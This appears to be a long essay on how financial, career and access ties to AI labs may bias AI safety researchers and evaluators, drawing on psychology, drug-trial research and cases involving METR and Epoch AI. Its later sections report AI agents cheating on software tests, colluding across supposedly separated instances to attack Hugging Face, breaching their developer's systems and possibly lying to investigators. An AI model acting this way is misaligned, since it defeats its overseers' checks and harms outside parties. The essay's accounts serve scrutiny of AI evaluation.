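The Trust's power is also limited. Under Anthropic's listing documents, the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and employees can vote on a few questions through a special class of shares. Mowshowitz reads the documents as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. If so, safety researchers on Anthropic's staff have a small formal say in the company's governance, and could in principle refuse to help the founders overrule the Trust.

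### Where safety researchers go to work

Most career ties are less visible than a seat on a board. Many people enter the field through training programmes. Among the best known is MATS, a 12-week research fellowship whose mentors include staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as well as from METR and the UK AI Security Institute. A fellow with a mentor at a lab therefore starts a career with a personal connection to that lab.

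*Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports 446 fellows over four years and says that about 80% of alumni work directly in AI safety or security. MATS explains in another call for applicants that the 80% refers only to people who finished before 2025. The figure is little help in measuring lab ties, because somebody on a safety team at OpenAI counts towards it in the same way as somebody at an independent nonprofit.

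Critics worry most about alumni who end up making models more capable. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, which reports a 2024 survey, lists three people doing what it classed as capabilities work. Two worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from an enormous body of data, although one of them described the job as "Alignment and pretraining". The third was helping to start companies meant to improve safety. The report originally listed five people but dropped two who had not finished the programme in the period it covered.

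Three is a small number, which fits Ben West's remark that he knew only a few people who had made this move. But people who have left safety work may be less willing to answer a survey from a safety programme. A later MATS survey, from the third quarter of 2025, has the same problem. It had 123 respondents, a little over a quarter of the fellows, and *Where do MATS alumni go?* warns that they were volunteers and "heavily skewed toward engaged/successful alumni". That sample would give an unreliable estimate of how many alumni joined labs.

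Senior moves are easier to trace because the people are well known. Joe Carlsmith, a senior adviser at Open Philanthropy, followed Karnofsky to Anthropic in November 2025. The OpenAI Foundation later hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient Giving, though to work on disease. These moves show that jobs at labs and their foundations are realistic options for senior staff at the field's biggest funder. They don't show how common such moves are, which would require also counting everyone who stayed or went elsewhere.

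Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and has long criticised Anthropic, claimed in an online discussion that more than half of the "talent-weighted" safety people in effective altruism work at Anthropic. "Talent-weighted" means that he gave more weight to people he considered more able. When challenged, he put the figure at about 55%, and said that he had made spreadsheets over several years and checked the number with other people. Using a list of organisations with full-time safety staff, he got a share for Anthropic "substantially above 50%", which he thought was an overcount.

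The person who had challenged Habryka doubted the 55% figure, especially if it was meant to include people without technical jobs. That doubt is sensible, because policy staff, grantmakers and campaigners mostly work outside the labs, so leaving them out would raise Anthropic's share. The share also depends on how people are weighted. Suppose that 200 safety people work at Anthropic and 400 work elsewhere. Anthropic then has a third of them, but its share rises to 56% if its people are counted as two and a half times as valuable on average. Habryka did not publish his weights or his list in the exchange, so 55% is best treated as a well-informed critic's impression, not a statistic.

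The two also disagreed about what such a number would mean. Habryka argued that employees defer to their employer more than people do in almost any other common relationship, so a community with half its talent in one company will tend to share that company's outlook. His opponent answered that a former head of MIRI had gone to work at Open Philanthropy without the two organisations coming to agree, and thought that Anthropic's leaders held very different views from most effective altruists in AI safety. Both could be right, because employees can disagree with their leaders in private while the organisation takes a single public position, and outsiders mostly hear the public position.

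### Joe Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

Carlsmith (2025) gives an unusually full account of such a move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He had worked at Open Philanthropy since 2019 and led the team that investigated the beliefs behind its spending on AI. At Anthropic he would help write the document describing the character and values the company wants Claude to have. He thought this might be the most useful thing he could do for AI safety, though he said he was uncertain.

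He joined Anthropic despite believing that technology like the company's had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future. He wrote that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He did not think Anthropic or anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He favoured restraint, enforced if necessary, until people know much more about how to build it safely. He also thought a time might come when Anthropic "should basically just unilaterally drop out of the race".

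Carlsmith also committed to continuing to think independently and transparently after the move. He had shown the post to the communications teams at Open Philanthropy and Anthropic before publishing it, but said that he was speaking only for himself. Showing a future employer such a post is normal courtesy. Readers can't tell whether the teams' review changed the text, but the published version still expresses strong views on extinction.

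A reader asked Carlsmith why he would accept shares in Anthropic when his job could require him to reach conclusions that would lower their value. Carlsmith agreed that this was a real conflict of interest, but noted that refusing the shares would not remove every pressure, because an employee might still avoid "making waves" to protect a salary. He weighed the conflict against how much he could donate, and also against his own security, his freedom to fund future projects and his family. He decided to accept the shares for now and to reconsider as he learned more about the job.

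Carlsmith did not pretend that the money was only for charity, which makes the rest of his account easier to believe. The sums are probably large. Another reader reported that Anthropic was offering mid-level engineers and researchers about $550,000 a year, though Carlsmith's pay may be quite different.

Readers also asked Carlsmith why he had not signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and a scientific consensus that it is safe. He replied that he had not yet worked out what kind of public support it made sense to require, but that he might still sign and that he supported the right kind of global prohibition. Working at a lab did not rule out signing, since several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had done so.

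Carlsmith's post is good evidence that a person can join Anthropic and say in public that what the company is trying to build may kill everyone. Criticising a particular decision by his managers would be a harder test, because it would be riskier for him. At Open Philanthropy he wrote long public reports on power-seeking AI and on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training. These give readers an unusually good baseline for judging whether the job changes his mind.

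### What people could say after leaving

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. OpenAI dropped the clause from its exit papers and released former employees from it, unless the company had also promised not to criticise them.

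Anthropic had used similar terms, which became public that summer. Employees accepted its clauses in severance agreements, in return for a payment on leaving. This was milder than a threat to shares they already owned, but some of the agreements were also secret. After Habryka raised the matter publicly, an Anthropic co-founder said the company had stopped using the clauses and would not enforce the old ones against people with safety concerns. He also said that some agreements had been unclear about whether a person could mention them. Former employees replied that theirs had been explicit, and one said they had tried and failed to get the terms changed. The replies show that the co-founder's statement was wrong about some of the agreements. Critics have called it a lie, but he may not have known what those agreements contained.

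Because of these clauses, researchers studying how staff who left either lab before mid-2024 judged it can't treat silence as approval. Someone who said nothing may have been content, or may have signed such a clause.

Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on the safety of future systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". He joined Anthropic later that month. He had direct knowledge of OpenAI, and his criticism may have been entirely fair, but a researcher who moves to a rival lab has less to lose by criticising the one he left.

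Daniel Kokotajlo took a greater risk by refusing to sign the agreement when he left OpenAI in 2024. He had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly, and he expected his refusal to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth. In June he and other current and former lab employees published an open letter asking AI companies to give up non-disparagement agreements that cover concerns about risk. He kept his shares because OpenAI backed down, but he could not have known this would happen when he refused to sign.

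## How can such ties change what people say and believe?

Daniel Kokotajlo could estimate what speaking freely might cost him because OpenAI had put the threat in a contract. People at safety organisations rarely face such explicit threats, but donors and labs can still influence them, sometimes without intending to.

Ties to labs could affect what people say and believe in at least five ways. Fear of losing money, and fear of losing access or a future job, change what people say but may not change what they believe. Loyalty to friends can change both. Deference to insiders changes what people believe, so they are sincere when they speak. Selection changes which groups have money and staff, and therefore which opinions the public hears most often, even if no individual says or believes anything different. These mechanisms would lead to somewhat different behaviour, so an observer has some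 chance of telling them apart.

### Fear of losing money

The director of a nonprofit reads a draft report that criticises a lab. She remembers that her largest donor owns shares in that lab and will decide in the spring whether to renew his grant. She guesses how he would react, thinks about the salaries she might not be able to pay, and softens the draft without the donor ever finding out.

The pressure on a group not to criticize a lab depends on how much of the group's budget is at risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that a group has a budget of $2 million and gets half of it from one funder. If publishing a criticism raises the chance that this funder won't renew by 10 percentage points, the expected loss is 10% of $1 million, or $100,000. If instead five funders give $400,000 each and only one has a tie to the lab, the expected loss falls to $40,000. If all five would react the same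 way, it rises to $200,000, because the whole budget is at risk.

The group is more likely to lose all five of those funders at once if they act together. Suppose all five would have renewed if the group had kept quiet. If each then decides separately, the chance that all five leave is one in 100,000. If they all follow the same adviser, it is one in ten. A long list of donors therefore gives less protection than it seems to if the donors share an adviser.

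The 10 points are only the director's guess. If her guess is too high, she may hold back a report that the funder would have welcomed. The calculation also leaves out any money that criticism might bring in. For example, a campaign group whose donors want the labs stopped could lose income by praising one.

Funders sometimes punish people. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), which compares tobacco and technology companies, gives an example from the University of Toronto. After law students there helped bring criminal charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor, Imperial Tobacco withheld the money it had regularly given to the law faculty's annual conference.

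If fear of losing money affects what a group says, the group should become gentler towards a lab as the lab's shareholders supply more of the group's budget, and harsher again if that money goes away. It should remain as blunt as before about labs in which its donors have no stake. Its staff should also be more critical in private than in print.

### Fear of losing access or a future job

Labs control things that safety researchers need, such as early versions of models and internal test results, and can stop sharing them without giving a reason. Social media researchers already face this problem. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, point out that scientists largely depend on the platforms for data, for experiments on real users and even for basic facts about how the products work. Abdalla and Abdalla think critical work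 on AI is nearly impossible unless companies open up systems they protect as trade secrets, so academics who want to do good have to expose themselves to a conflict of interest.

The pressure to keep a lab's goodwill varies widely among researchers. Someone who studies a lab's lobbying from public records has little access to lose, while someone who tests its unreleased models could lose the ability to do her research. If fear of losing access matters, the tester should be more careful about what she says, even if both researchers have the same funder and the same opinion of the lab. She should also become more outspoken if the lab cuts her off, although resentment would have the same effect.

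The hope of a job can make individual researchers careful about what they say about labs with which they have no tie yet. A young researcher on a short fellowship might apply to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind within two years, so she has a reason to be polite about all three, even if her current employer has a dozen unconnected donors. If this caution is common, junior researchers should be more guarded than senior ones with secure posts, and anonymous surveys should find harsher opinions of the labs than signed articles do.

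Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic shows that labs don't require silence about the dangers of AI. A job-seeker has more reason to be careful about what she says about a particular company's conduct or the people who would interview her.

### Loyalty to friends

Friendships with a lab's staff can affect what someone says and believes even if she has no money at stake. If she has lived or worked with them, she may know them as kind and conscientious. When the lab breaks a promise, she looks for an explanation that fits what she knows of them. If she can't find one, she still has to decide whether to say publicly that her friends did something wrong.

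Psychologists have measured a similar discomfort in the laboratory. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes an experiment in which advisers recommended one of two dice to choosers. A roll of die A was worth, on average, more than twice as much as a roll of die B. Some advisers would get a roll of their own only if the chooser picked B. When these advisers recommended B without disclosing their interest, 52% of choosers followed the advice. When the advisers had to disclose it, 81% did, although they trusted the advice less.

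The choosers said disclosure made turning the adviser down more uncomfortable. The researchers call this discomfort insinuation anxiety. Once both people know about the conflict of interest, a chooser who rejects the advice hints that the conflict has corrupted the adviser. Choosers were less likely to take the bad advice if they could decide in private or had time to think.

The prizes were small, such as a $5 gift card, and the choosers presumably had no friendship to protect. The anxiety could be much stronger in AI safety, where asking whether Holden Karnofsky's marriage affects his view of Anthropic insinuates bias in a man the questioner may know. But it could also be weaker for writers, who can spend weeks on an article and don't have to hand it to its subject in person.

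If loyalty affects people's judgement, we would expect them to criticise a lab's policies more readily than the individuals who made them. We would also expect them to blame circumstances when their friends' lab fails and bad character when a rival does. But someone who has known a lab's founder for ten years may know enough about him to have good reason to trust him, so a lenient judgement isn't necessarily mistaken.

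### Deference to insiders who know more

An outsider who disagrees with a lab's employee often has good reason to move towards his view, because he may have seen models and plans that the lab has not made public. But if his job has biased his view, she will pick up the bias along with the information. She will then repeat it sincerely, and nobody will find a motive for it in her finances.

This mechanism depends on whether a role can bias an honest person's beliefs. The best evidence comes from experiments that assign roles at random. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) paired business students as plaintiff and defendant in a $100,000 lawsuit over a road accident. Both students read the same 27 pages about the case and guessed what a judge had awarded, with a reward for guessing well. In pairs given no special instructions, the plaintiffs' guesses averaged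 about $22,000 more than the defendants', a large gap given that the actual award was $30,560.

The students got their roles at random, so their earlier opinions can't explain that gap. People in AI safety choose their employers, so it is much harder to separate the effect of a job from the beliefs that led someone to take it.

The same researchers had found earlier that warning people about the bias did not reduce it. People who heard the warning expected the other side to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. Asking people to list the weaknesses in their own case worked much better. The average gap between the two sides' guesses fell below $5,000, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%. Many people in AI safety have read a great deal about cognitive biases, but these results suggest that reading alone won't protect them.

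Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated an earlier experiment with a similar design, in which some participants learned their role before they read the case and others learned it afterwards. Those who knew their role first settled less often, as in the original, but the effect was substantially smaller. The bias is probably real but may be smaller than originally measured. The result also supports giving more weight to opinions people formed about a lab before they had any tie to it.

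The same bias could affect people whose job is to campaign against the labs, since the experiment gives no reason to think plaintiffs judge a case better than defendants do.

An outsider who knows that an insider owns shares could try to allow for that when judging what the insider says. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether people manage this. Participants guessed the value of a jar of coins, with help from advisers who had better information. The guessers earned more for accuracy, but some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When these advisers had to disclose their incentive, they exaggerated more, and the guessers didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. Disclosure therefore left the advisers better off and the guessers worse off.

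Loewenstein and colleagues suggest two reasons for the extra exaggeration. Advisers may inflate their advice because they expect people to discount it. They may also feel that, having given a warning, they no longer have to be fair.

Later research makes the harm to listeners less certain. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) studied disclosure using house prices. Sah repeated that research in 2019 and found little or no sign that disclosure made the people receiving advice either less accurate or more sceptical. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge that experiments have produced conflicting results on whether disclosure helps, and argue that it works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. A lab employee who gives an honest opinion about the risk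 of extinction isn't lying, and nobody can check that opinion against a known answer.

If outsiders defer to insiders, outsiders' private and public opinions should match, and they should make the same mistakes as insiders and change their minds soon after insiders do. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, 2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022, and found that industry-funded papers increasingly cited other industry-funded papers. This is compatible with insiders learning mostly from each other, but companies often work on similar problems with similar equipment, which could produce the same pattern without any deference.

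### Selection

Selection can change which views are common in a field even if nobody is afraid, loyal or deferential. Donors give to groups whose work they like. Those groups hire people, publish more and train newcomers, while groups that donors dislike stay small or close. After some years, most of the field can agree with the donors even though nobody changed their mind to please them.

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how this happened in medicine, with terrible results. An irregular heartbeat comes before most heart attacks, so doctors hoped that drugs to steady the heartbeat would prevent them. In the late 1970s cardiologists disagreed about how to test these drugs. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard was cautious and measured whether patients died, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the heartbeat became steadier,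 which took days or weeks and cost far less.

Drug companies chose to work with the researchers Morganroth and Winkle. Morganroth's views stayed the same after he took their money, but Winkle's changed when he found signs of deadly side effects. He began to test the drugs more rigorously, and the companies cancelled his contracts. Researchers who kept their funding published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels. Their quick method of testing drugs became normal even among scientists with no industry money. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By then the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

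To rule out the possibility that money influences researchers unconsciously, Holman and Bruner built a simulation in which funding has no effect on how scientists reason. Twenty scientists compare two treatments, one that works 50% of the time and one that works 45%. Each scientist's method has a quirk that may make either treatment look better or worse than it is. The scientists share their results with colleagues and update their beliefs by the rules of probability.

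A company then pays for extra experiments by any scientist whose method makes its inferior treatment look good enough. From time to time a newcomer replaces one of the scientists. The newcomer copies the method of an existing scientist, and is more likely to copy one who runs many experiments. Even a small amount of company money made the scientists significantly less likely to settle on the better treatment, and more money made them less likely still. The money had no such effect when all the scientists used the same method, because the company had no reason to prefer one scientist to another.

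The simulation assumes that the company knows from the start which scientists' methods suit it, though no real funder does. Later modellers removed that assumption and made the company learn by trial and error, but it could still lead the scientists to the wrong answer.

Adding an independent funder can increase a company's influence on research. If a public body gives grants to the most productive scientists, it will favour those whom the company has already made productive. In AI safety, a foundation with no lab ties could make the same mistake by judging applicants on track records built largely with money from lab shareholders.

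Selection doesn't require anybody to do bad research. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018), which models how propaganda affects policymakers, makes this point and finds that a company may gain more by publicising other people's favourable results than by producing biased results of its own. Even without giving grants, a lab could likewise help the researchers it agrees with by inviting them to speak or recommending their work to officials.

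Holman and Bruner's argument requires that researchers start with different views, that the field reward merit, and that funders be able to choose whom they support. AI safety arguably meets all three conditions. MIRI and the circle around Dario Amodei and Karnofsky disagreed before Anthropic existed, and a few funders have greatly influenced which approaches grew. The main difference is that the drug companies wanted evidence that would help sell a product, whereas a donor who works at Anthropic may simply want to fund the best safety research she can find. But regardless of where she got her idea of the best research, it will still shape the field.

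The Moloch essay, the 2026 post that compared safety groups with an institute dependent on a drug company's money, applies this reasoning to Anthropic's employees. It argues that they could shape the field without coordinating, because they get much of their information from the same places, know many of the same people, own shares in the same company and use the same advisers on giving. Their donations could therefore be similar enough to matter, even if some employees gave very differently. The essay predicts that the money would favour evaluations that feed into Anthropic's own safety rules and research that improves its products. Groups that want Anthropic to slow down or stop, such as PauseAI, would get little.

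The essay also gives the case against this. Anthropic's thousands of employees disagree about many things, including the company's own safety policy. Some of them may fund campaigns for a pause, just as some drug company employees give to groups that criticise the industry. The author accepts that the weakest step in the argument is the one from many separate preferences to a captured field.

A reader of the essay added that selection starts when Anthropic hires people, since those who join tend to believe in its approach already, and the author agreed. This makes employees more likely to give to similar groups, but it also makes the charge less serious, because they would be funding what they believed in before they were rich.

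Modest differences in funding growth are enough to change a field. Suppose half of all safety funding goes to groups friendly to the labs and half to groups that want binding limits on them. Funding for the friendly groups then grows by 30% a year and funding for the others by 5%. After five years, the groups that want limits have 26% of the money. They may not feel neglected, because their budgets have grown by more than a quarter.

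The essay's forecasts suit this mechanism well because they are about budgets, not opinions. Some concern Anthropic's share of funding and the slow growth of groups that favour binding limits. The author also expects the budget of METR, the nonprofit evaluator, to grow more slowly than those of evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless METR finds substantial money from governments or other sources outside the industry. The author admits that METR could do well or badly for unrelated reasons, and had no figures for how funding was divided at the time, so someone would have to establish a starting point before testing the forecasts.

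Someone could study donors' reasons as well as their budgets by comparing donors who own lab shares with similar donors who don't. If both kinds of donor neglected the same groups, owning shares would be a poor explanation for the neglect.

New money from governments and older foundations could weaken selection, but only if these funders choose differently. A foundation that asks the field's best-known experts where to give may support the same groups as everybody else. The essay's author also accepted that good conflict-of-interest rules at existing grantmakers might block much of the effect, but didn't know what rules they had.

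Mistakes that come from selection may also last longer in AI safety than they did in cardiology. Researchers corrected the heart-drug error by counting deaths in a proper trial, which many of the industry-funded scientists helped to run. The essay's author points out that nobody can yet measure success at preventing a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Researchers can measure some things now, such as how often a model deceives people, but otherwise the field relies on the judgement of experts, many of whom work at labs or closely connected groups. The opposite error would also be hard to correct, because if donors had mainly selected for alarm, no trial would soon show that the field was too frightened.

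### What sponsorship does to drug trials

Medicine has the best evidence on how much funding matters overall. In 2017, Lundh and four co-authors updated Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review of papers that compare company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways. It covered 75 papers that compared more than 8,000 trials in total, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

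Sponsored studies were 27% more likely than independent ones to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 60 out of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 76 out of 100 sponsored ones would. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. They had only four papers on harmful side effects, too few to tell whether sponsorship made a difference.

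The usual checks for poor methods did not explain the gap. Sponsored studies did as well as others on most of these checks and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who got which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often. A company can also influence a result through choices these checks don't cover, such as which rival drug to test against, or by funding only trials it expects to succeed.

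Newer figures show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 92% of trials paid for entirely by industry favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of trials that combined industry money with other funding. Both groups had some industry money, so the comparison can't show what fully independent trials would have found.

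One apparent exception, *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes*, found no significant link between funding and conclusions in 67 trials of infant formula with added bacteria or fibres. But 32 of the 40 industry-sponsored trials (80%) were positive, compared with 7 of the 11 that had other funding (64%). That gap is nearly as large as the one in the Cochrane review, and with only 11 trials in one group, the researchers could easily have missed a real effect.

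These numbers don't transfer directly to AI safety, so the 27% isn't an estimate of how biased a safety group is likely to be. A company that sponsors a drug trial wants to sell the drug, and a favorable result is worth a lot of money to it. Most safety grants pay for research, training or general running costs, and the funder has no single result to hope for. The comparison works better when a lab or its shareholders pay for a report on whether that lab's model is safe to release.

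The medical evidence shows that good methods and honest researchers are not enough to rule out an effect from funding. The gap between results and conclusions also suggests that a safety group might report its test results accurately but interpret them too favorably.

### Technology companies and research on their products

Research on technology is closer in subject to AI safety, but its evidence is weaker. Abdalla and Abdalla studied computer science professors at four leading North American universities. Among those who had published on AI ethics and whose funding they could trace, 58% (19 of 33) had received grants or awards from a large technology company. When they also counted past jobs and funding for graduate study, the figure rose to 97%. They could not trace the funding of another 16 professors, and elite universities may attract more company money than others.

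In the same data, 48 of all 83 AI professors with traceable funding, also 58%, had received money directly from companies. The companies funded AI ethics researchers about as often as other AI researchers, so these figures give no sign that they were singling out potential critics. The study didn't examine whether funded professors reached friendlier conclusions. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) didn't either. It finds a conflict of interest in about a third of peer-reviewed papers on language technology, but doesn't claim that this is a problem in itself.

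Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that their comparison with tobacco is imperfect. Technology companies have arguably done more good than harm, and the damage they cause is harder to trace than a death from smoking. Lawsuits forced tobacco companies to reveal their plans, but no comparable documents exist for technology companies, so the researchers don't accuse them of intending to bias research.

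Bak-Coleman and colleagues came closer to measuring an effect by examining 295 papers about social media in leading scientific journals and searching public records for each author's recent links to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. About half the papers had at least one author who had worked for one of these companies, taken its money or collaborated with its staff. Fewer than half of those papers disclosed the link. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the total years of company funding and collaboration.

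Papers with company ties were more common in research on how people share misinformation and less common in research on the dynamics of the platforms. Selection would produce this pattern if companies preferred research that blamed users over research that blamed their products. The researchers say they can't prove that company money caused the pattern. Scientists who study how networks behave may simply need less help from companies.

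Companies have redirected research before. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Coca-Cola, which funded a great deal of research on the link between obesity and lack of exercise. The link is real, but studying it drew attention away from sugar. The paper also describes how researchers can apply different standards to favorable and unfavorable findings. A Meta study of its platform's benefits used a looser threshold for statistical significance than later studies, done with Meta, of the platform's possible harm to the 2020 American election. One of the later studies found that people who left the platform voted for Donald Trump slightly less often, a result that was not significant under the stricter threshold but would have been under the looser one. Stricter thresholds are normal when a study tests many outcomes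 at once, so this may have been good practice, but the difference favored Meta.

Both problems could arise in AI safety. Judging a lab involves far more discretion than running a statistical test, so people could easily demand stronger proof that a lab broke a promise than that it kept one. Donors who favour technical research, whether or not they own lab shares, could also draw so many people into useful work on making models safer that few are left to study whether anyone should build them.

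## Can evaluators that depend on a lab's cooperation report freely?

METR takes no payment from labs for its risk assessments and turns down donations from lab employees. It isn't short of money, having raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But it cannot test an unreleased model without the developer's agreement, so it could still lose a lot by annoying a lab.

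### What an evaluator needs from a lab

Evaluators need access to the model, ideally in versions the public never gets. The public version usually refuses dangerous requests, so evaluators who want to test what a malicious user could do with the model need a version that doesn't refuse. They also need internal information, such as records of past incidents, and permission to publish what they conclude from it. A lab can deny any of these or grant less than they asked for.

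Finding out why a model misbehaved requires more access. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, led by OpenAI's former head of policy research, Miles Brundage, also argues that credible audits require deep access, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

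Most of METR's evaluations have needed a company's consent. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations since 2023, 12 of them in partnership with the developers. METR did the other three without any company involvement, on Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen that anyone can download.

*Who Funds the Watchdogs*, from the newsletter itbb, argues that dependence on funding limits how critical an evaluator can be, while dependence on access limits what it can find out. The distinction is useful but a little too neat, because fear of losing access can also soften criticism. The bigger difference is that money is easier to replace than access. When METR investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. METR could have paid for these itself, since they were worth less than 1% of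 what it had just raised, but only OpenAI had the records of what its agents did.

### METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The post began with a warning that METR had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the text. OpenAI had supplied a version of the model without its usual safeguards, the model's unedited written reasoning, and answers to questions about risk.

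The main finding was awkward for OpenAI because METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on its software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR was trying to measure the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither number reliable. The approval process did not hide the result, which The Decoder reported under the headline *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

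METR's other conclusions were more favourable to OpenAI. It did not believe the model could fully automate AI research, partly because of the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly because of other test scores OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had also noticed and reported the model's bad behaviour, which METR took as a reassuring sign about the company's monitoring. Both judgements are reasonable, but they rest partly on information that OpenAI chose to provide.

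A footnote about OpenAI's approval explained that METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that the review was for confidential information. METR said it had not changed its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. If METR had decided from private incident records that the model was too dangerous to release, OpenAI could have stopped it from telling anyone. There is no sign that OpenAI used this power, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

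### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

A month later OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reached conclusions unflattering to OpenAI. It found that hundreds of agents which OpenAI had meant to keep apart had cooperated in the attack, and that the attack grew out of attempts to cheat on a test.

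OpenAI set the dates that the investigation could cover. Its scope excluded earlier incidents in training, the agents' later breach of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. The three investigators had expected to spend two days at OpenAI, but after they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice. The extra visits brought the total to six days and gave them much fuller records.

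They had so much to read in so little time that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to do it. METR found that the model often accepted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and couldn't rule out that it had lied. An outside team with more time might have relied less on AI, although METR thought an investigation at this speed would have been impossible without it.

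OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the terms. METR stated at the top that, apart from the redactions marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. The most important marked redaction concerns an internal research model, copies of which made up about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI withheld some of the context about how it had trained and used this model because it regarded that information as intellectual property, but anyone trying to work out why the agents behaved as they did would want to know it.

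In June METR said that it did not change its tone after OpenAI's review. In August it said that OpenAI's feedback had led to edits to "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone". It also said that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that it did not want to discourage them from calling in outsiders after serious incidents. METR wrote that these considerations "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process".

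METR's own statement is unusually direct evidence that a lab tie affected what an evaluator published, since critics normally have to infer this from timing or silence. METR also said that it stood by its substantive claims, and nobody has shown that any of them is wrong. This was partly strategic restraint with a public-spirited motive, because even an evaluator with no interest in its own future would want labs to keep inviting investigators in. Readers still can't tell which sentences the restraint affected, because they haven't seen the earlier drafts.

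### A critical review of Anthropic

METR was blunter about Anthropic in May 2026. Anthropic had published a report on the risks of its models. METR (2026) reviewed the section on whether AI could speed up AI research and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, which METR thought was weak evidence because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR also thought Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

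Anthropic did not punish METR for this. It let METR staff move into its offices in October, and METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's next risk report in October and November. OpenAI also brought METR in to study the Hugging Face attack a few weeks after the unflattering post about GPT-5.6 Sol. The fear that one critical report will end an evaluator's access therefore looks exaggerated. But METR had questioned whether Anthropic proved its case, which harms a company less than a finding that it must delay a product.

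### OpenAI's money and FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks progress in AI, published FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI had paid for the work, but under their contract Epoch could not say so. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that OpenAI was funding the work or that it would have access to most of their problems and solutions.

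The funding became public on 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, where no earlier model had scored above 2%. Contributors complained, and in January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them. Epoch had told only some contributors that a lab was involved, and had not named it. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, but outsiders had no way to check this.

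Epoch said that it would tell future contributors at the outset who was paying and who would see their work. It also published an account of OpenAI's rights over the problems and arranged to withhold the solutions to some of them from OpenAI, so that it could test models on problems whose answers the company had never seen. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and reported a score of about 10%, which shows that Epoch was willing to publish a number well below its funder's. The gap doesn't prove that OpenAI cheated, because the released model was not the one OpenAI had tested in December and the two tests also differed in other ways.

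The main failure was therefore a lack of disclosure. There is no evidence that Epoch falsified a result, but the mathematicians were still harmed, since some might not have contributed if they had known. FrontierMath also shows that evaluators sometimes need to keep information from labs. In one arrangement described by MINT Research, staff at Google DeepMind say that Google cannot see the evaluator's test questions.

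Transformer reports that Epoch still accepts money from large AI companies, but Epoch now also has a very large donor in the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 for general support. In March 2025, soon after the row with contributors, Coefficient Giving had given $70,000 for FrontierMath.

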